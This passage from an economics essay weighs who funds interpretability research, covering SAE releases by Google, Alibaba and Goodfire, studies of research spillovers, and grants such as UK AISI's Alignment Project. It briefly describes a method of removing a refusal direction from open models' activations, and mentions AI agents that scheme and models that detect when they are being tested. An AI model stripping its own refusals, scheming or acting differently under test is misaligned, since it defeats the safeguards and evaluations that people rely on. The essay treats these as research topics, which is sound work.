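Hosted services can also disappear. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a free interface for exploring a model, but according to a February 2026 note, the company has deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface. Released files last longer. The SAEs from Lieberum and colleagues remain available more than two years after their release, and people with copies could keep sharing them if Google stopped.

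### What the developer decides

The releases count against the argument that companies will not supply public goods. Google gave away tools that must have cost a great deal, and a direct competitor benefited. No grant or law appears to have required this. Alibaba followed with a set of SAEs for much larger models than those most universities could have trained SAEs for.

Google probably benefits from its open releases. Gemma Scope 2 came with a list of open problems the company wants others to work on, such as detecting jailbreaks, finding hidden goals and explaining why a model's stated reasoning does not match what it does. If a university solves one of these on Gemma, Google can apply the method to Gemini without paying the researchers. This is similar to how companies learn from outside research in Cohen and Levinthal's theory. Google therefore has a reason, but no obligation, to keep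 releasing tools as long as outsiders do useful work with them.

The company still chooses the model, the method and the release date. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and the tools for it nine months later, a long delay when a model can be out of date within a year. Alibaba has released newer models since Qwen-Scope, and the small coding set described above may well be the first SAEs that outsiders could use for any of them. The method matters too, because a university's cheapest project is usually one that uses whatever a company has just released. Google's interpretability team said in the Gemma Scope 2 paper that it was "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures", yet most of what it gave outsiders was SAEs and closely related tools.

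Some releases also leave out material that safety researchers might want. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 30 per cent of the features from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 per cent from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. These totals include dead features, which never become active, as well as harmful ones, most of which concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. Goodfire offered the full versions to safety researchers who asked by email. This is a sensible compromise, but the company decides who counts as a safety researcher.

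Alibaba sets broader conditions. It distributes Qwen's SAEs under Qwen's own licence, and it also bans using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" or to produce content that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks the rules automatically loses permission to use the SAEs, and the project's owner has the final say on what the rules mean. A researcher who wanted to publish a way of switching off a model's refusals could reasonably wonder whether Alibaba would consider the work scientific. Google's licence creates no such doubt, so Gemma Scope is closer to a pure public good than Qwen-Scope, even though anyone can download either.

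Smaller developers also withhold tools. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* describes two SAEs, trained to compare the original model with a version that had further training, but releases only the one for the original. A grant could have required the release of both. It could also specify which model to cover and when the tools must be ready, as long as the model's weights are open.

If Google never released another set, a funder could probably commission a similar one for the next good open model for a few million dollars, mostly for storage and staff. Commissioning one for Gemini would require Google's agreement.

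## How much of the benefit goes to those who did not pay

Google gave its SAEs away, so nearly everyone who benefits from them paid nothing. Download counts don't measure the size of that benefit. Economists have the same difficulty with research in general and have approached it in two ways. Some estimate how one company's research affects the output and value of other companies. Others study cases where a research tool suddenly became easier to get, and count the research that followed. Their best-known studies concern ordinary corporate research, genes and laboratory mice, so applying them to interpretability takes some judgement.

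### Knowledge gained and customers lost

Other companies can learn from a company's research, but they can also lose customers to the better product it leads to. An economist who checked only whether companies do better when others do more research would measure the combined effect. The distinction matters for policy because companies might be doing too much research if the lost customers outweighed the learning.

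Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close American companies are to one another in technology and, separately, in the products they sell. Two companies are close in technology if they patent the same sorts of thing:

closeness of i and j = (Tᵢ·Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|)

Here Tᵢ lists the share of company i's patents in each technology class. The result is 1 if two companies have the same share of their patents in each class and 0 if they have no class in common. If one company has all its patents in speech recognition and another has half there and half in robotics, the result is about 0.71. Closeness in products is calculated with the same formula, using each company's share of sales in each industry instead of its patent shares.

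For each company, the economists then added up all other companies' accumulated research spending, giving more weight to those with similar technology. This total measured the knowledge the company could learn from. A second total, giving more weight to companies with similar products, measured the research that might draw customers away from it. Many companies are similar in one respect but not the other, so the economists could tell the two effects apart.

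Companies in a booming field might all do more research and sell more without learning anything from one another. To address this problem, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. If a company does better after a tax change leads companies with similar technology to do more research, a boom in demand is a less likely explanation.

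They found that the return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015. They put the return to society at 57.7 per cent and the return to the company at 13.6 per cent, compared with 55.0 and 20.7 per cent in the earlier study. The new figures come from two short calculations:

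return to society = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

return to the company = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

The 2.345 is the typical company's yearly output divided by its accumulated research. A company's output grows by 0.015 per cent when its own research grows by 1 per cent, and by 0.231 per cent when the pool of knowledge around it grows by 1 per cent. The 0.086 is the percentage by which a company's market value falls when its product rivals' research grows by 1 per cent. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of that fall is lost output and half is lower prices.

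Multiplying out each term shows where the money goes when a company adds $100 to its accumulated research.

| Effect | Extra output a year |
|---|---|
| The company produces more | $3.50 |
| The company takes business from rivals | $10.10 |
| **Return to the company** | **$13.60** |
| Other companies gain knowledge | $54.20 |
| Other companies lose business | −$10.10 |
| **Return to society** | **$57.70** |

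On these figures, about three quarters of what a company gains from its research is business taken from other companies, which is worth nothing to society as a whole. Almost all the benefit to society comes from knowledge that other companies pick up. A company deciding how much research to do would count the business it takes and ignore the knowledge others gain.

Lucking and colleagues call this a rough analysis. It treats all companies as equally large and equally connected, and counts only effects within the United States. But when they let the estimates vary over time, both returns were about the same in 2015 as in 1985.

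### Why the average may not fit interpretability

The ratio of about four to one happens to match the invented example used earlier, in which the largest developer received a quarter of the total benefit, so that example is not extreme. But the ratio is hardly evidence about interpretability, because it is an average across research in every industry and the data end several years before anyone trained an SAE on a large language model.

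Patents are also a poor guide to what interpretability researchers learn from one another, because these researchers mostly share results through papers and code. A developer probably passes on more than the average company when it publishes a finding with working software, and less when it keeps a finding secret. Anthropic has done both.

This method is hard to apply to frontier developers because they are close in both respects, training similar models and selling them to the same customers. If Anthropic's interpretability research helped Google make a better product but also led Google to lose some customers, an economist with data on only a few such companies would struggle to measure the two effects separately.

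Another difficulty is that the method measures benefits in sales. Preventing an accident adds nothing to anyone's sales, so the estimates would miss much of what people hope to get from interpretability. They would also count as a gain anything that helped a competitor build a more powerful model, though some people who worry about AI would call that a harm.

Bloom and colleagues found that research by small companies benefited others less, because small companies tend to work in technological niches. I don't expect this to hold for a company like Goodfire, because its methods can apply to anyone's model.

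Lucking and colleagues found that companies tended to do more research when their product rivals did, and that this tendency grew stronger over time. Amodei seemed to be counting on this kind of response when he told competitors who disliked Anthropic's lead to invest more themselves.

### Genes that one company held for two years

Studies of a single tool estimate how much research is lost when people cannot use the tool freely, rather than the whole benefit.

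Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post each sequence on an open website within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, started sequencing in 1999 and published a draft in 2001, two years before the public project finished. During those two years, 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data were available only from Celera.

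Celera's terms were not especially harsh. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research without paying, but nobody could pass it on, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, although they knew the genes would soon be free.

By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. Part of the difference arose because the public project had first targeted genes already known to matter in medicine, which left Celera with less promising ones.

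Williams dealt with this by comparing Celera's genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and how much scientists had already written about a gene did not predict the year. Research on each group increased in the year it became public. Several years later, though, the genes released in 2003 were less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease than those released in 2002. The results were consistent with an extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of a year's research. Across all her tests, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

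Celera may still have left the world better off. The public project sped up its plans after Celera entered, and earlier sequencing could have been worth more than the research that the restrictions prevented. Taking Celera's entry as given, Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment might have worked better than the restrictions. A government could have bought the data and put it in the public domain. It could make a developer the same offer for a set of SAEs.

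### Mice that became easier to get

In the second case, access changed for a tool that was already in use. DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch off a gene in one kind of tissue, and Onco mice were prone to cancer. Scientists needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that replaced these requirements for academics with a one-page form and a small fee.

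*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used these agreements as a natural experiment. Scientists who engineer a new mouse publish a paper about it, and later users of the mouse normally cite that paper, so the citations are a fair record of the research done with each mouse. The study compared citations to 130 papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice with citations to 2,041 papers on mice that the agreements did not affect.

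In the working paper, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) estimated that the agreements raised citations by 30 per cent after an adjustment period of about two years. The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years after that period and 43 per cent in later years. It was larger for Cre-lox mice, which had been very hard to obtain, than for Onco mice, which scientists had often shared informally.

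Most of the extra research came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited the mouse rose by 38 per cent. Citations by those who had already cited it rose by 13 per cent, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The later papers also used more keywords that nobody had previously connected with that mouse. A fee or a form can easily stop a laboratory that only wants to try a tool, even if it may not stop one that already knows it needs the tool.

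The size of the effect is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *Économie de la science*, a set of lecture slides by one of the economists (Aghion, 2016), reports a stricter check that allowed citations to the affected mice to follow their own trend. The immediate increase fell from 30 to about 15 per cent and became only weakly significant, although citations then grew about 5 per cent a year faster than before. The increase among newcomers was no longer significant at first, but it also grew over time.

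Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements, even though having to share a tool is supposed to give people less reason to create it. That is encouraging, but their creators were largely academics, who gain from being cited. A company that hopes to sell its tools might respond quite differently.

The third study concerns biological resource centres, which check, store and distribute materials such as cell lines. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern looked at materials that moved into such a centre some years after scientists had first published on them. After the move, citations to the original papers rose by more than half compared with similar papers whose materials had not moved. Patents did not restrict access to these materials, but scientists apparently used them more once somebody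 was responsible for their quality and could reliably supply copies. Stern also worked on the mouse study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

Shared software such as Neuronpedia and SAELens is probably the closest match, since it does for SAEs roughly what a resource centre does for cell lines. Furman and Stern's result suggests that paying for upkeep can be worth as much as paying for new tools.

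Celera's experience suggests that even mild restrictions matter. Alibaba's vague licence conditions and Goodfire's request for an email would not stop a determined researcher. The mouse study suggests that such restrictions would mostly put off people who had not yet decided whether the tool was worth their time, and nobody would notice that those people were missing.

Delay may do more harm in interpretability than it did in genetics. A human gene is as interesting in 2026 as it was in 2001, so a year's delay just postpones research on it by a year. Researchers lose interest in a language model much sooner, so the nine-month wait for Google's Gemma 3 tools may have taken up much of the period when people wanted to study that model.

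In other respects, sharing an SAE matters less than sharing a Cre-lox mouse. A laboratory that could not get the mouse would have needed a lot of time and money to make one, whereas a university can train an SAE for one layer of a small open model quite cheaply. Withholding an SAE like that would prevent little research. Releasing an SAE for a closed model would also achieve little, because outsiders need the model's activations to use it.

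The studies also cannot show how much research was new overall. If a scientist switched from an unaffected mouse to a Cre-lox mouse when the fee disappeared, the comparison would record an increase even though she did no more research. Interpretability researchers can switch just as easily. Some papers that use Gemma Scope would otherwise have been about Llama or Qwen, so counting them all overstates how much research Google's release added.

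### How sparse dictionaries spread

The history of the SAE shows more directly who paid for what. The idea behind it, describing data as a combination of a few items from a long list, or dictionary, came partly from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, trained a program to rebuild small patches of photographs in this way. The items it learned resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. The US National Institute of Mental Health supported the work, presumably for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

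In 2021 Olshausen also helped apply a sparse dictionary to the language model BERT, in a collaboration between the University of California, Berkeley, and Facebook. In September 2022 Anthropic used its investors' money to publish *Toy Models of Superposition*, which explained why a network might store more concepts than it has neurons and suggested sparse dictionaries as one way to recover them. In December, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, a privately funded start-up in London, followed that suggestion and reported early results with SAEs.

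The next step came largely from outside the big companies. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four others, several of them independent researchers, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing through the non-profit group EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave the researchers credits for using its models to label features. Anthropic published a more detailed study of a tiny language model the following month, then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet in a May 2024 paper that Cunningham co-wrote. OpenAI announced a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 in June, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July.

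Each group used earlier results without paying the people who produced them. Public money mattered most at the beginning, when nobody could have predicted how the research would be used, which is the pattern Nelson and Arrow described. After 2022 companies paid for most of the work, but donated computing and a few people without a large employer behind them still made a difference, though it is hard to say how much. Anthropic was already working on the same idea, so without Cunningham's group the field might have lost only a few weeks.

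The speed of adoption is also a poor measure of benefit. Less than a year after Gemma Scope, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested that the field had put too much into SAEs. Free tools and exciting results can draw people to a weak method as quickly as to a good one, and the time they spend on it is also part of the spillover.

### When the spillover is a harm

Some people in AI safety worry that interpretability research helps developers build more powerful models before anyone knows how to control them. The best evidence for this involves induction heads, which Potts also cites as a success. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current word in a text and copies whatever came after it. Anthropic described these mechanisms in detail in 2022. Later that year, a group led by Stanford researchers used a test based on induction heads to work out why an alternative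 to the transformer, the standard design for language models, was bad at language. They redesigned the alternative to pass the test, and a hybrid of the new design and a transformer predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar size.

That is a clear and quick case of a capability spillover, but it may not have changed much. Researchers had used similar memory tests for years before anyone described induction heads, so the Stanford group might have found the weakness anyway. A broader influence on how engineers think, which came up in the online argument over developers' motives, would be almost impossible to test.

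Users would welcome small fixes such as Alibaba's work to stop Qwen from mixing languages. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might still count them as a harm, because they make a powerful product easier to sell.

Misuse is easier to document. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that in 13 open chat models, refusing a harmful request depended largely on a single direction in the activations. They found the direction by difference-in-means, comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and then removed it:

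h′ = h − (h·r)r

Here h is the model's activations and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. With that direction removed, the models answered most of the requests they had previously refused. Other people soon used the technique to make and share versions of open models that hardly ever refuse. This does some harm, but perhaps not much, since people with a model's weights could already remove its refusals with a little more training. The probes that Google uses to catch cyberattacks also rely on the same kind of simple direction.

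Harms of this sort could reverse the argument for a subsidy. In the invented example, the fifth unit of research costs $10 million and brings $32 million in benefits, so it is worth doing. If it also did more than $22 million of harm, the developer would be right to stop at four, even though harm was not its reason for stopping. Nobody has a credible estimate of the harm from a typical interpretability project. The harm surely varies widely between projects, which is a reason to look at what each grant would release and to whom, rather than treat the whole field as safe or dangerous.

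### Benefits that cross borders

Like developers, governments that fund interpretability research benefit others who did not pay for it, because a published finding is as useful abroad as at home. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, spread from American universities to companies and volunteers in the United States and Britain, and then to Alibaba in China, which has since published tools that Americans can download.

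A government has less reason to pay for research when much of the benefit goes to other countries. In the invented example, the q-th unit of research is worth $160 million/q to the whole world, and each unit costs $10 million. A government whose own residents and companies receive a quarter of the benefit would want only four units, because the fourth is worth $10 million to them. The largest developer already buys four, so the government would add nothing. If its residents and companies received half of the benefit, the government would want eight units. The efficient number is still 16, and each country would prefer the others to pay for the rest.

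In practice, knowledge does not spread quite so evenly. Lucking and colleagues note much evidence that people and companies learn more from others who are nearby. A country that pays for research also trains researchers, many of whom stay and are better able to use what other countries publish. It therefore gets more than its share of the benefit, though this advantage is probably smaller in a field where the main products are files that anyone can download.

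A government that tried to keep the results at home would lose most of what makes the research worth funding publicly, including the chance that someone abroad finds a mistake in it. The Human Genome Project shared its results instead. American agencies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of it, laboratories in several other countries contributed, and they all gave their sequences away within a day. Williams notes that laboratories that broke this rule could expect it to count against them when they next applied for a grant.

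## Who pays now and whether public money would add to it

Whether a government grant adds research depends on what others would have funded without it. Nobody publishes total spending on interpretability, so the evidence comes from company announcements, lists of grants and acknowledgements in papers. Most of the published sums cover AI safety in general or alignment research, the wider effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

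### Developers, start-ups and company grants

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose what they spend on interpretability, but their releases give a rough idea of their effort. Of the nine open releases compared earlier, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire each made two, and Alibaba made one. A hypothetical developer that employed 40 people on interpretability, at $1 million a year each for pay and computing, would spend $40 million a year, more than the largest public alignment programme described below awarded in its entire first round.

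Start-ups rely on investors. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and $150 million in February 2026. This money also has to cover sales and ordinary engineering, so the totals overstate Goodfire's research budget. Some investors evidently expect interpretability to make money, but their investment is weaker evidence of demand than customers paying for it.

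Martian, another interpretability start-up, has offered a $1 million prize for interpretability research, focused on models that write code. It wants new methods to be tested against simple ones, such as linear probes and prompts, although such tests could embarrass an interpretability company. Martian also considers the field "severely underinvested" in mathematical foundations, such as a definition of a correct explanation. It therefore agrees with Nelson and Arrow about basic research, though $1 million will not fund much of it.

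Other companies' grants fund safety research more broadly. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers who study the safety of open-weight models up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. These credits help pay for computing but not salaries.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, runs an AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. One recipient, Apollo Research, proposed "black box" monitors for scheming AI agents, which don't use the agents' internals.

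### Philanthropists

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded interpretability research for years. Its *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* records $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger to do research, write open course materials and mentor newcomers. Open Philanthropy also awarded $15.7 million through an earlier call for alignment projects, and lists five interpretability researchers among the recipients, including Bau and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University. Some grants are hard to classify. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* records about $1.6 million for a group that studies how a model's training data and design affect the way it generalises, which is close to interpretability but not quite the same.

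The newest grant is much larger. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has promised $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing. The money is for alignment theory, partly automated with AI, and for rigorous experiments. A small part of the base will go to other researchers and to shared infrastructure. Resolution does not say how much will go to interpretability.

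The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Government grants can take many times longer, so if a government wanted to fund the same people, a philanthropist might well have done so first.

Coefficient Giving is one of several large donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists it with Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a seminar at Ohio State University in March that explained to faculty the grants available from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving.

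### Governments

Governments pay for some interpretability research through grants that don't have "interpretability" in their names. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) acknowledges two awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), one of them for early-career academics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) received European Union money and used computing in Slovakia that an EU recovery fund paid for. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) received money from both the NSF and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit.

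*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) acknowledges nine funders: the Israel Science Foundation, the European Union, a US Army laboratory, DARPA, the NSF, an Israeli scholarship scheme, a joint MIT-IBM laboratory, Hyundai and Coefficient Giving. If one of them had declined, the project would probably still have gone ahead, perhaps with fewer people, and nobody could say how much of the paper exists because of any one funder.

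The table below lists programmes with a published budget. An asterisk marks money for alignment or AI safety in general. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, leads the Alignment Project, the largest public alignment programme in the table, and runs a smaller Challenge Fund. In the United States, the NSF pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric and leads the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which shares computing with researchers.

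| Payer | Programme | Amount | Period | Interpretability share | Must results be open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic, OpenAI | In-house teams | Undisclosed | Ongoing | All | No |
| Investors | Goodfire | $200M in two rounds | 2025–26 | Most, but not all research | No |
| Martian | Prize | $1M | One-off | All | Unclear |
| Thinking Machines | Tinker credits | Up to $50,000 each* | From August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
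| AI Safety Fund | 11 grants | Over $5M* | One cohort | Apparently small | Unclear |
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $160M*, of which $52M is conditional | From July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Open Philanthropy | Geiger's group | $737,000 | Two years | Most | Course materials, at least |
| Open Philanthropy | Timaeus | $1.6M* | January 2025 | Closely related | Unclear |
| Open Philanthropy | Deep learning call | $15.7M* | Before 2025 | Five named researchers | Unclear |
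| Several donors | FAR.AI | Over $30M* | Committed in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK AISI and partners | Alignment Project | Over £27M* | First round, 2025–26 | One of about a dozen areas | Case by case |
| UK AISI | Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 each* | From March 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| NSF | National Deep Inference Fabric | $9M | From 2024 | Nearly all | Its software is open |
| NSF and partners | NAIRR pilot | Mostly computing, not cash* | From 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |

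Adding up the amounts would give a meaningless total, because they cover different periods and mostly different subjects. But the table makes it fairly clear that philanthropic grants for alignment are now large enough that public money could displace a donor's spending as easily as a developer's.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists its scope as alignment, control and interpretability. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to more than £27 million (about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used). According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them, and the project funded 60. If all the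 money went to those 60, the average grant was about £450,000.

According to the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research organisation, one of these grants will fund five researchers to work full-time for two years on how AI models detect that someone is testing them. Lindsey's team encountered the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The money for UK AISI's project comes from public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropists, venture capitalists and four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The UK government said at the launch that Amazon's contribution includes free computing credits. The arrangement resembles the cooperative laboratory that Nelson suggested, but with a government in charge. Google is not on UK AISI's list of backers, though it can read whatever the project publishes and has given away expensive tools of its own.

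OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that developers are in the best position to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but it sees no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wants outsiders to work on ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working, because it does not know which approaches will last. This resembles the economic case for paying someone else to do basic research. OpenAI presumably also gains some goodwill from a government that may one day regulate it.

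OpenAI says its contribution did not influence which projects were selected. But the rules allowed for such influence, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria.

UK AISI's announcement does not give the number of interpretability projects. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability as one of about a dozen research areas. If the projects and money were split equally among those areas, interpretability would get five projects and a little over £2 million, but its true share could be much higher or lower. UK AISI admitted that its published questions focused on scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, because its own staff and collaborators had worked on that. None of the three projects in its announcement is straightforwardly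 about interpretability. LawZero, a non-profit, is designing a system whose reasoning people can inspect. Two economists and their colleagues are applying the theory of incentives to AI. Ganguli and Eva Silverstein at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

Public funding does not always require public results. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) leaves publication restrictions to be settled case by case, and notes that projects with venture capital may have commercial information to protect. Recipients own what they invent, although The Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it. Some of the research could therefore become a club good, partly funded by the public.

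The second round of grants from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* has not happened. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said in February 2026 that the round would open that summer. By August, the project's website described a similar programme as "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute still expected to run other academic grants. Advocates of public funding often worry that a company could drop interpretability after a bad year, but in this case a government's plans also changed within six months.

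### What the rejections show

The Alignment Project turned down more than nine in ten applicants. Giving each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants the average grant would have required about £330 million more. That figure is closer to a measure of demand for grants than of unmet need for alignment research.

Applying took little work. The first stage asked for a problem statement and a list of deliverables, each of at most 500 words, and a 200-word budget. One person could submit several ideas. UK AISI encouraged people turned down by two of its earlier schemes to apply, and it welcomed applicants who were new to the subject. Making a scheme this open is a good way to find unexpected ideas, but it also reliably leads to a high rejection rate.

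Each application also had to pass five tests: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. The fund gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the rejected proposals failed a test and how many were good but could not be afforded. Some of the rejected researchers will have found money elsewhere or done the work anyway.

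The shortlist is more informative. These applicants had worked with a UK AISI adviser for several weeks, and 41 of the 101 still received no funding. OpenAI says its contribution increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the round could fund. At £450,000 each, its £5.6 million pays for about 12. So reviewers apparently had roughly a dozen proposals they liked but could not otherwise have funded. This is decent evidence of some unmet need for alignment research, but very little evidence about interpretability, since those dozen could all have been about something else.

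The figures could also understate the need. Applicants had six weeks in late summer, and the project normally reimburses recipients' costs each month, which is awkward for a small group with no savings.

Additionality is the research that happens only because of a grant. UK AISI's *Grants* asks Challenge Fund applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Whether the research depends on the grant is the right question, but every applicant has a reason to say that it does. Samuelson saw the same problem in asking people what a public good is worth to them.

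### When public money replaces private money

Crowding out happens when public spending leads private payers to spend less on the same thing. In the invented example used throughout, the q-th unit of research is worth $40 million/q to the largest developer. Each unit costs $10 million, so the developer buys four.

Suppose a government buys three units of the same research that the developer would have bought, and the developer can use them for free. A fourth unit is still worth $10 million to the developer, so it buys one unit instead of four. The total stays at four, so the $30 million of public money has added no research. If the government buys six units, the developer buys none and the total rises by only two.

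Government money has quite a different effect if it pays for something that makes the developer's own research more useful, such as better shared software. If this raised the developer's benefit to $60 million/q, the developer would buy six units itself, because the sixth would then be worth $10 million to it.

| What the government does | Public cost | Units the developer does | Total units | Added units |
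|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Buys 3 units of the same research | $30M | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Buys 6 units of the same research | $60M | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Buys 16 units of the same research | $160M | 0 | 16 | 12 |
| Pays 75% of the developer's costs | $120M | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Pays for tools that raise the developer's benefit to $60M/q | The tools | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The efficient amount in the original example was 16 units, 12 more than the developer buys. If the government bought only the missing 12, the developer would stop buying its four, so the government would have to buy all 16. A subsidy would cost the government less. The sixteenth unit is worth $2.5 million to the developer, so the developer will do 16 units if a grant covers the other $7.5 million of each. The government then pays $120 million and the developer continues to pay $40 million.

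Companies could claim the tax credits proposed in the Federation of American Scientists memo by relabeling ordinary engineering as interpretability. A tax inspector would have a hard time telling the two apart, because researchers such as Potts already define the field broadly in good faith.

Crowding out matters less if the companies would have kept their research secret. When each developer in the example kept its results to itself, they bought ten units between them for $100 million, with a net benefit of $73 million. If a government buys three units and publishes them, the largest developer buys one more and the others buy none, so private spending falls from $100 million to $10 million. But the net benefit rises to about $263 million, because everyone can use the three public units and the companies stop repeating one another's work.

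The effect of a grant also depends on how companies spend the money they save. A developer that drops three units of interpretability research has $30 million to spend on something else, possibly on making its models more capable. Someone who wants safety research to keep up with capabilities would see that capabilities spending as a drawback of the grant, even if the total amount of interpretability research had not changed.

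### Evidence from other kinds of research

Economists have studied whether public research money replaces private money in many industries, though not in interpretability. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000), Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of statistical studies. Eleven of the 33 results they counted showed public money replacing private money overall. Nine of those 11 were among the 19 results for single companies or smaller units, and two were among the 14 for whole industries or countries.

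Part of the gap between company-level and industry-wide findings may be real, since a company that wins a government contract might cut its own spending while its competitors learn from the results and spend more. Only an industry-wide study would catch both effects. But some of the gap is probably an illusion, because governments and companies both put money into fields that look promising. David and colleagues also complained that most studies did not make clear what experiment they were trying to imitate. Their review is a good reason to doubt claims that public money always replaces private money, or never does.

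*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, comes much closer to an experiment. It studies grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees organised by scientific topic judge applications and separate institutes, mostly organised by disease, hold the budgets. An application's rank within its committee strongly affects whether it gets money, so one of two equally good applications can miss out because it faced stiffer competition in its committee. As a result, some research areas get more money than others largely by luck.

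An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. That count included patents that built on similar research the NIH had not funded, so it would have been lower if public grants had simply pushed companies out of the area.

This is the best evidence that public basic research can help companies do more, and one part of interpretability resembles that kind of research. When a university works out how networks store concepts, a developer can use the idea in its own tools. But drug companies mostly leave basic biology to the NIH and make their money from patented products. Anthropic and Google do a lot of basic interpretability research themselves, so a public grant for similar work could displace some of theirs. Patents are also a poor proxy for findings that make models safer.

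*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, uses military spending to test whether public research money adds to private spending. Military spending often rises for reasons that have little to do with the prospects of a particular technology. The study covers industries in rich countries and individual French companies. A 10 per cent increase in research paid for by governments led to a 4.3 per cent increase in research paid for by companies. Employment of researchers also rose, so the extra private money did not go only into higher pay.

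Applying the 4.3 per cent to interpretability would be a mistake, because the estimate comes from industries in which governments were already big customers. Suppose companies spend $100 million a year on interpretability and governments spend $5 million. A 10 per cent increase in public money would be $500,000, and the formula would implausibly predict that it draws in $4.3 million from companies.

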